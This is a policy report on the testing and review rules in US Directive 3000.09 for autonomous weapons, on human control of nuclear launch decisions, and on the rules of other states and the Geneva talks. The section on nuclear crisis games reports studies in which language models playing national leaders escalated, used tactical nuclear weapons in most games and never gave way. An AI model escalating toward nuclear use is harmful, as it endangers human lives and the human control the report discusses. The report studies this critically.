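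Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must go through verification and validation, followed by realistic trials. Verification checks whether engineers built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. Developmental trials are meant to find faults while the design can still change. In operational trials, forces use the weapon under combat-like conditions.

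Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and attack the software as a hostile hacker would. If the weapon uses AI, they must also show that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. These duties apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, a clause that Scharre notes was not in the 2012 text. The clause matters because some faster purchasing routes get little attention from the Secretary's office.

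Testing continues after the first operational trials. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief tester, decides what data to collect and how much testing to repeat. After any change to the system, further testing must show that critical safety features have not deteriorated. The 2012 version of the directive prescribed regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests on new software. The 2023 version allows any of the "best-available" methods and encourages simulation.

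Testers must identify any new "operating state" and study how the weapon behaves in it. A change to the rules for moving between states may require retesting the entire system. This provision would have been relevant to Patriot, because the second shootdown of 2003 resulted from moving a launcher from one state, standby, to another, ready.

The services must also monitor fielded weapons for changes in their surroundings. A system that recognised vehicles well in a desert may need new trials before it is used in a snow-covered city, even if its code has not changed.

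### How much testing is enough

The 2023 Directive sets no numerical standard that weapons must meet in testing. The 2012 version required testing and training measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, whereas the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence". Scharre calls this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch counts six uses of the new phrase, which does not appear in the 2012 text. The new wording is more accurate, because no number of trials can guarantee that a weapon will never fail. But nobody can show that a weapon has fallen short of "sufficient" until someone sets a numerical threshold. The Directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

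Suppose that the threshold for an autonomous weapon were fewer than 1 wrong engagement in 1,000, and that testers had to show this with 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the weapon would pass any single trial with probability 0.999, and it would pass *n* independent trials in a row with probability 0.999 to the power *n*. The testers want a flawless run to be too unlikely to put down to luck, so they need

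0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

So the testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the total to about 4,740. If the programme can run only 100 trials and the weapon passes them all, the testers have shown a failure rate below about 3 in 100.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in 2003 that the Defense Science Board examined. If each sortie had given a Patriot battery one chance to make a mistake, that rate would have meant about 41 mistaken engagements. Showing that a system meets a threshold ten times stricter would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

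The calculation also depends on the trials being independent and resembling real use. Three thousand runs at the same test range, with the same targets and weather, amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical, but the result is only as accurate as the simulator's model of the weapon.

An enemy deliberately undermines the second assumption by looking for a weapon's weak points and repeating whatever works. A munition might make a mistake once in 10,000 ordinary encounters, but once in five when the enemy has disguised its vehicles as civilian lorries and left real lorries nearby. If the testers never tried this trick, the munition would probably pass all 3,000 trials. If the enemy then used it in a tenth of encounters, the overall failure rate would be about 2 in 100, twenty times the threshold, even though the trials were accurate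 for the conditions they covered.

The 2023 Directive requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which means that testers should play the enemy, although they can only try the tricks they think of. It also requires rapid reprogramming, so that engineers can respond when a new trick appears. But software corrected in a week has not been through the 3,000 trials run on the earlier version. Engineers can rely on the earlier results only as far as they can show that the change did not affect the rest of the system's behaviour. This is difficult with a neural network, because retraining it on one kind of target can affect how it recognises others.

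Under the Directive's revised definition of failure, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not eliminating them, while still accomplishing the mission. Human Rights Watch objects that for some weapons, such as those that target people, the right answer may be never to engage at all.

### Which weapons are exempt from senior review

Autonomous weapons need senior review unless they fall into an exempt category. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, but only if they have no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously. The other exemptions are for:

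- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, and that target only equipment ("materiel");
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again by targeting only equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

The 2023 directive adds an exemption for uncrewed vehicles and widens the one for crewed ships and bases. Scharre explains that the 2012 text required a supervised weapon to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The weapon can now be located elsewhere and protect a base over a network. Its operator must still be able to stop it in time, but may now depend on a data link to do so. The directive does not specify whether a weapon still counts as supervised if the link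 fails.

Scharre also noticed that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles isn't limited to defense against fast or massed attacks. On a literal reading, a supervised gun on an uncrewed boat could fire at a single slow vessel even if the gun had never needed senior approval, although the law of war and the rules of engagement would still apply.

Restricting a weapon to "materiel" targets protects people less than it seems to. Scharre reads the term as covering aircraft and vehicles, most of which have people inside. A weapon that misidentified Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane, as a fighter would still have been aiming at a materiel target.

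Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, argued that the whole revision seemed designed to make it easier to bring such weapons into the arsenal. The wider exemptions support his argument, but other changes make it harder for a weapon to avoid review. Pentagon purchasing rules must now require programme staff to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding, which Scharre compares to a box they have to tick. A previously approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

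### The two stages of senior review

A weapon that is not exempt needs three signatures before formal development and three before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer, sign both times. The third signer is different at each stage because the Pentagon split its old acquisition and technology office in two in 2018.

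| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations show that it works, with the actual displays, training and tactics |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish within its limits, stop, or get operator input | No separate check |
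| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate check |
| Testing | Plans are ready | Results cover realistic conditions, and engineers can correct faults quickly |
| Safety and security | The design minimises failures | Safeguards and a monitoring system are in place |
| AI principles | Plans are ready | Deployment and use will comply |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

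All three officials have to approve, so any one of them can block a weapon. The second stage does not repeat the specific checks on time, area and non-targets, so the officials have to rely on test results to judge whether the finished weapon works as designed.

"Formal development" begins at Milestone B for the largest programmes, when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. For smaller programmes, it begins after a preliminary design review. "Fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use, even if it is officially still a prototype, but does not include tests, exercises or experiments.

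A working group supports the three officials. It includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and planners from the Joint Staff, all government employees or serving military personnel. The group filled a gap in the 2012 process, and its role is only advisory. A service that is unsure whether its weapon needs review can consult it. At the January 2023 briefing, the Pentagon official said his colleagues were "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the Directive.

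### Two weapons on the flowchart

The Directive's flowchart reduces the exemptions to four questions. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process.

The first example is a radar-guided gun on a crewed frigate. In automatic mode, it fires at incoming missiles and drones without waiting for permission, while a sailor watches and can stop it. The second is a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles until it finds a target. An army wants it to search a valley for 40 minutes and attack any self-propelled howitzer of a certain model. Neither weapon has been reviewed before.

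| Question | Ship's gun | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it only for semi-autonomous use? | No, it has an automatic mode | No, it picks its own targets by type |
| Is it a supervised defence of crewed ships or bases, against equipment, in a fast or massed attack? | Yes | No, it is for attack |
| Is it a supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels, against equipment? | Already exempt | No |
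| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? | Already exempt | No, it carries explosives |
| Result | Ordinary acquisition process | Senior review, twice |

The gun still needs testing, a legal review, usable controls and a written record of why it is exempt. It remains exempt if the navy later mounts it on an uncrewed escort ship to protect that ship. In 2012, that move would have required senior approval. But a captain who wants to leave the gun in automatic mode to attack vehicles on shore must first go through the review, because that use is not defensive.

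The munition's classification depends on the definition of a "specific target group", which excludes a group defined only by vehicle model. Scharre considers this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. If an operator had picked out six howitzers on live video and sent the munition to attack those six, it would have been semi-autonomous and exempt, even with the same airframe, warhead and recognition software.

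At the first stage, the officials would ask what the munition does after forty minutes, or if the wind carries it out of the valley. They would also ask how it tells a howitzer from a bulldozer, and whether it would attack a howitzer parked beside an ambulance. Before fielding, they would look for the answers in the trial results, including those from trials with decoys. If they approved the munition and the army then retrained the software to recognise fuel lorries as well, it would very probably need both reviews again, because its set of targets would have changed and lorries are much easier to confuse with civilian traffic.

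It is harder to tell whether the directive requires review of a munition that could choose its own targets but whose operators are ordered not to let it. Just Security notes that forces already field some weapons that only doctrine and policy limit to semi-autonomous use. The flowchart's exemption for a weapon "only intended to be used" in a semi-autonomous way might cover such a munition. The policy clause is stricter and requires review of weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The army could reply that it does not intend anyone to use the autonomous mode, but the text does not clearly settle whether that is enough to avoid review.

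### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Scharre calls this effectively an escape clause. The Directive does not define urgent need, put a time limit on a waiver, or require the Pentagon to announce one, though Congress has since asked for notice.

The 2023 version made waivers easier to request. The 2012 version listed the two under secretaries "and" the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, which suggested that all three had to ask together. The new version lists three under secretaries "or" the vice chairman, so one official can now ask even if the others object. The Deputy Secretary still decides whether to grant the waiver.

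It is less clear whether the Deputy Secretary can waive legal review. The 2012 Department of Defense directive expressly excluded legal review from the waiver. The 2023 directive omits that exception, and its list of checks that the Deputy Secretary may waive includes both the preliminary and the completed legal review. But the waiver applies only to the senior review and its checks. The 2023 directive separately requires the services to conduct a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify, and to test it realistically. On the natural reading, a weapon covered by a waiver must still undergo legal review and testing, but the three senior officials no longer have to confirm that these have been done.

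## Human control of nuclear launch decisions

Directive 3000.09 leaves judgment over the use of force to commanders and operators. For nuclear weapons, only the President can order their use, and nobody else has to agree, according to the Congressional Research Service's primer on nuclear command. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes perhaps half that. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

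### From warning sensor to launch order

Nuclear command and control covers the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, advise the leader, and transmit and authenticate a launch order. In the United States, infrared satellites first detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, within about a minute of launch. Ground radars detect the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Officers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, compare the satellite and radar data and report how confident they are that the attack is real.

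If a warning might indicate a real attack, the President joins a conference call. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, describes the options, most of which planners prepared in peacetime with the targets already chosen. The President picks one and reads out a code from a card as proof of identity. The Pentagon's command centre then sends a short coded order to the crews. They check it against codes in their safes before launching the missiles, which nobody can recall after launch.

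AI could enter at any of these steps, and a mistake at an early one affects everything after it.

| Step | Who does it now | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Software detects and tracks; officers judge | Merge sensor data and estimate whether an attack is real | A convincing false alarm |
| Advice | Commanders and aides brief the President | Summarise events, predict the enemy's next move, rank the options | One option looks like the only sensible one |
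| Targeting | Planners match weapons to targets | Find mobile missile launchers, propose new targets | A strike on the wrong site, or a larger one than the President meant |
| Message handling | Command posts send orders; crews check them | Route orders around damaged links, spot forgeries | A real order gets lost, or a false one passes |
| Launch | Crews carry out the order | Replace the crew | A launch that nobody chose |

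Early warning is the most automated step in a nuclear launch decision. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that early-warning systems already use partly automatic tools to detect and track launches. The United States is now modernising its whole early-warning network. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that AI is being integrated into nuclear systems and that the safety rules for this are missing.

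### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack because simulated attack data had entered the live warning computers. Missile crews received a preliminary alert, fighters took off, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

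On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, then a changing number of others. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own screens showed no missiles, and the sensors had detected no launch. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in a device that relayed warning data. The device constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with twos. The chip failed the same way three days later.

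Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated both alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. They concluded that the machines had produced wrong information and that the people had judged it correctly.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, could not launch anything, but his report would have gone up the chain of command to people who could. Ground radars could not confirm or refute the warning for several minutes. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust such a new system. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

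In the two American cases, officers could check the screens against sensors the fault had not affected, and almost any competent crew would have reached the right answer. Petrov had only his own reasoning, and he later admitted he had been far from certain. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he thought a colleague with purely military training might have passed the warning on. People cite his case more than any other to argue for keeping humans in charge, but it is also evidence that the outcome can depend on who is on shift.

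### Perimeter, a partly automatic system

The Soviet Union feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, so it built Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman describes the system in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it.

Perimeter was normally off. In a crisis the leadership could activate it, and the system would then check whether sensors had registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Designers had also considered a version without the officers, but the leadership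 rejected it.

The people in the bunker had the final decision, but all their evidence came from the machine. They could not see the explosions or telephone Moscow. It is uncertain whether they would have felt free to refuse.

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way to slow the decision to launch. A leader who saw a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation no longer depended on his surviving. This is a serious argument, because false alarms are dangerous when leaders feel pressure to fire before the missiles land. But it holds only if the system never mistakes an accident or an earthquake for an attack after its communication links have failed. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

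States also have an incentive to make nuclear launch systems more automatic, because a threat made in a crisis is more believable if the person making it cannot back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. In 2025 they published survey experiments in which British members of Parliament and the British public considered an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. Threats that relied on an automated launch system could seem more credible and could make respondents more willing to back down. Survey answers are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do, and the researchers call such systems extremely dangerous, but they identify a reason why a state might refuse to promise human control.

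### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends this commitment beyond the launch to the warnings and advice the President receives beforehand, but the review does not specify which actions are critical or what the human must do. Because the commitment is only policy, a later administration can replace it.

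Britain and France had joined the United States in a nearly identical pledge earlier in 2022. The State Department included the same commitment in the first version of its declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but left it out of the November 2023 version.

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, the only Republican of the four, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act to turn the policy into law. The bill would have denied federal money for using any autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch. Unlike most texts that use the phrase, the bill defined it, as human control over the choice and engagement of targets and over the time, place and manner of use. Neither chamber voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress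 ended in January 2025, although some websites describe it as passed.

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that prohibited, among other uses, removing the human from the loop in the actions covered by the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. These are the actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The framework accompanied the memorandum that President Trump rescinded in June 2026.

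On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first joint statement of this kind by China and the United States. The statement has no legal force and no means of verification, and it is narrower than the 2022 review because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. Even so, China had now made a commitment that an American official had publicly asked it and Russia to make that May.

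A month later, Congress made it US policy, in section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a President's decision requires positive human action. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation. The group also calls it the country's first policy on the subject, which overlooks the 2022 review. The section put the policy in statute for the first time, so a President could no longer withdraw it alone. But as a statement of policy, it gives no official a specific duty and does not cut off funding if the Pentagon ignores it.

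In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other countries how they carry out those policies. The preamble mentions shorter response times, distorted decisions and hallucinations (fluent but false AI output).

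The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that all the nuclear weapon states opposed it or abstained. The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation had attacked a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards "a global governance regime".

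Several of those states had already made their own promises of human control, so their votes do not show that they want machines to launch missiles. The resolution went further than those promises by covering the whole command system and calling on the states to describe their safeguards to outsiders. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, even when they use the word "demands".

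### Two Senate texts of 2026

Until 2026, no US statute had banned a particular use of AI in nuclear command. In June of that year, the Senate Armed Services Committee included such a ban in its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, as part of a wider framework for autonomous weapons. The draft would prohibit using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as quoted by the Arms Control Association.

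Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), on 2 June, eight days before the committee finished its draft. The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select nuclear targets or to execute a launch or detonation. Gillibrand later voted against the committee's draft, which passed 18 to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*.

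The clauses differ most clearly on targeting. The committee's would allow a program to search satellite images for mobile missile launchers, rank them by value and assign a warhead to each, provided that a person decided to launch. Gillibrand's would forbid the program from assigning warheads, and probably from ranking the launchers. It is less clear whether it would forbid the search, because finding a launcher is arguably not the same as selecting it.

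The committee's wording bans machines from making the launch decision, whereas Gillibrand's bill bans AI from the "execution" of a launch, even after a President has ordered it. Her bill uses the definition of AI in a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Read literally, this might include quite old technology, such as the fuze in some American warheads that measures the warhead's path and adjusts the moment of detonation. Congress surely does not mean to ban these fuzes, but a bill that banned AI from executing a detonation would need to exempt them explicitly. The committee's wording largely avoids this problem. It also covers autonomy as well as AI, so it would apply to a simple rule-based launcher that contained no machine learning.

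Gillibrand's bill also addresses the earlier steps. It would require a senior official to approve in writing each "high-consequence" use of AI, after realistic testing and a legal review, and to ensure that operators can override the system. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment. The definition of high-consequence uses mentions nuclear command, control and communications in general, but the list of uses that the Secretary of Defense must designate names only nuclear targeting and launch, where the bill already forbids the use of AI. Whether an AI warning system needed approval would therefore depend largely on the Secretary.

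Both texts are directed at the Pentagon, and neither would obviously stop a President or a White House aide from asking a commercial chatbot a question during a crisis.

| Rule | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | US policy | Actions critical to informing and executing the President's decision |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | None | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
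| Section 1638, 2024 | Statute, but only a statement of policy | Nuclear safeguards, including checks on orders and human execution |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | None | The whole nuclear command system |
| Senate committee clause, 2026 | Binding if enacted | The decision to initiate a launch or detonation |
| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | Binding if enacted | Selecting targets and executing a launch; approval for other high-consequence uses |

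On 8 December, the two leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated with the House. The committee's nuclear ban can take effect this year only if that text contains it and becomes law.

### A human decision on a machine's evidence

The committee's ban would allow a President to order a nuclear launch based on AI analysis and advice, because a human would still decide to initiate it. For example, satellites might report 40 missiles. One AI model merges the satellite and radar data and estimates a 97% probability that the attack is real. Another drafts a briefing that predicts most American missile silos will be destroyed in 18 minutes and lists a large counterstrike first among the options. The President has six minutes to decide, agrees to the counterstrike, and reads out the code.

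The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review goes further, calling for a human in the loop for the actions that inform the President. But an officer who only glances at the 97% figure and forwards it would still meet that standard. The officers in 1979 did better because they had other information to check.

There is still a good case for using AI in warning systems. A better classifier might have recognised sunlight on clouds in 1983. Software that compared every screen with the raw sensor data could have flagged the faults of 1979 and 1980 within seconds, before bomber crews started their engines. Agahi notes that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. Getting the assessment to the President sooner would leave more time to think. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings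 opportunities as well as risks.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how large the gain could be, and what could cancel it. Let the chance of a surprise attack be 1 in 1,000 each year. Let the satellites catch a real attack 99% of the time and raise one serious false alarm every ten years. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.1) ≈ 0.01.

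So about 99 in 100 alarms are false. An AI filter that cut false alarms by 90%, to one a century, without missing more real attacks would raise the chance that an alarm is real to about 9 in 100. But each remaining alarm would still be ten times more likely to be false than real, and the officers on duty would be less inclined to doubt it because they might never have seen the system make a mistake.

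A second sensor helps more. Suppose that radars confirm 95% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms. If radar confirms the first sensor's warning, the chance of a real attack rises from 9% to about 90%, assuming that the two sensors make mistakes independently. If a single model interprets both feeds, and half of its errors about the first feed carry over to the second, the same confirmation raises the chance to only about 16%. The screen would show two sensors in agreement in both cases.

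Satellites have observed thousands of missile tests, space launches and conventional strikes, so a model can learn what a launch looks like. But there is no real data on the most important input, a large nuclear attack, because nobody has ever recorded one. A model's confidence that one is under way must therefore come from simulations. An enemy could also feed the sensors false data designed to fool the model.

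### Language models in nuclear crisis games

Advice is harder to test than warning because crises have no agreed right answer, so researchers have instead had language models play the leaders. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries over 14 turns. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

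Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more demanding test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes made a move more violent than the one the model had chosen.

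At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games, which ran for 329 turns in total. All-out nuclear attack was rare. No model surrendered or fully gave way, even when it was losing, and models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive as a known deadline approached.

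These numbers are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in reality. Twenty-one games among three models is a small sample, and the companies have since replaced all three models. The games had winners, which rewards boldness, and no human leaders played the same scenarios for comparison. The finding about deadlines is the most relevant here, because a model that looks cautious in a test without a deadline could behave differently when a missile warning leaves only a few minutes to decide.

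The committee's ban would keep such a model from making the launch decision, but not from advising the person who makes it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, think that current systems are dangerous in that role too. They warn that AI can amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. A careful adviser, human or artificial, could also point out what a frightened leader has missed. Payne's games don't show which effect is larger, because no person in them took advice from a model.

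The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to search its own systems, now including AI, for ways that error or sabotage could lead to nuclear use, a process called a fail-safe review. Congress ordered an independent American review of this kind in the fiscal 2022 NDAA, before language models were widely used. Gillibrand's bill would require that whoever is accountable for a high-consequence system have the information needed to understand its main recommendations, as far as technically feasible. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest a simpler safeguard, which is to give officers a line to the radar and satellite stations that bypasses the model, so they can ask whether the stations have seen anything.

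## Rules in other countries and the United Nations talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Forces outside the United States follow the general law of war and any rules their own governments have set. Diplomats in Geneva have been trying to agree on common rules since 2014.

### What binds other forces

Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence set this standard in a June 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. A person may supervise the weapon live or control it by setting its operating limits in advance. A commander could therefore release a munition and lose contact with it, as long as she had first set where, for how long and against what it would operate. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous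 weapon, but the government declined.

The UK Ministry of Defence set out more detailed duties in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, issued in November 2024. It covers all military AI, so it would apply to a targeting program like Lavender, which the Pentagon's 2023 Directive does not cover. Defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer serious ones to a higher level for approval. Most of this work falls on the people who buy and build the software. The publication is an internal instruction, so superiors can discipline someone who ignores it, but a civilian injured by a strike cannot rely on it in court.

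Australia has explained its approach mainly in papers for the UN talks. A 2019 paper describes control as a series of checks, from design, testing and legal review through training and rules of engagement to an evaluation after the attack. The commander has to stay within the limits set at earlier stages and judge whether the weapon suits the conditions at the time. No single person has to catch every error, which is sensible, but people at each stage may assume that someone else did the checking.

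Britain and Australia belong to the International Criminal Court, which can try their commanders for war crimes if their own courts will not. This is the strongest outside enforcement available, but prosecutors generally have to prove that a commander meant to attack civilians or knew that the attack would hit them. An officer who merely trusted a bad classifier would therefore probably escape conviction.

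NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They resemble the Pentagon's five. The governability principle requires systems to allow appropriate human-machine interaction, and users must be able to take steps such as switching a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. NATO cannot punish a member that disregards the principles, and an officer under NATO command is still bound by national law.

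The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is enforceable, with large fines, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company builds the system. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's drafters considered international law a better place for rules on weapons. The exemption does not cover military systems when they are used for policing, so a police chief who borrowed the army's recognition software for a football match would have many duties under the Act.

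### China, Russia and Israel

China has told the UN talks that it would ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines by five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, operates without human control through the entire process, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and its indiscriminate effect would already make it unlawful. If the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, a maker could avoid it by adding a way to stop the weapon.

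China's 2022 working paper sets a surprisingly strict standard for an "acceptable" weapon, requiring that people be able to suspend it at any time. A munition without a data link would fail that test, although it could pass under the British policy or the Pentagon's 2023 Directive. But China has proposed to ban only the weapons it calls "unacceptable", and many weapons fit neither description. China has published no counterpart to the Directive to guide its commanders on those weapons.

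Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that international law already applies in full to weapons with AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. According to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he called human control important but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control. He also argued that such weapons can reduce harm to civilians.

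China and Russia are parties to Additional Protocol I, so, unlike the United States and Israel, they have a treaty duty to review new weapons. No international body checks whether they carry out these reviews.

Israel also considers existing law sufficient and has no public directive on autonomy. But in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings, its Supreme Court limited attacks on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. The army may attack them only if it has well-founded information and no less harmful option, such as arrest, and it must investigate afterwards. This seems to require an officer to verify a name that Lavender suggested. Israelis and Palestinians can petition the court, but they would have trouble proving what part a secret database played in a particular strike.

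### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It works through five protocols, each on a type of weapon or its remains, such as mines or blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would like a sixth protocol on these weapons.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed that November. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (another name for the law of war) applies fully to these weapons. People remain responsible for decisions to use them, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and the weapons must operate within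 a responsible chain of human command. The principles also call for legal reviews and warn against treating machines as if they were human. They are vague on the central question of human control, stating that human-machine interaction "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life.

The principles are not legally binding, but they settled that the law of war applies. Since then, states have mostly argued about whether that law is enough. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, told Reuters in March 2026 that some states want new rules because the law of war places duties on states and people but none on machines, as ThePrint reported. Russia and the United States think the existing duties are enough.

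### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters of new rules favour two tiers, the first prohibiting some autonomous weapons altogether and the second regulating the rest. Nearly everyone can accept that outline because the first tier can be written to cover almost no weapons. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Australia and four other countries proposed draft articles that would prohibit only what the law of war already forbids. Applying China's five characteristics would have a similar result.

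The ICRC wants the first tier to cover much more. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning every autonomous weapon designed or used to be triggered by the presence of people. The ICRC found it hard to picture a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. It also feared that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

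In the second tier, the ICRC would restrict the remaining weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose status does not depend on how they are being used at the time. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops. If the troops get off before the munition arrives, the bus is a civilian object again, and the munition may not detect the change.

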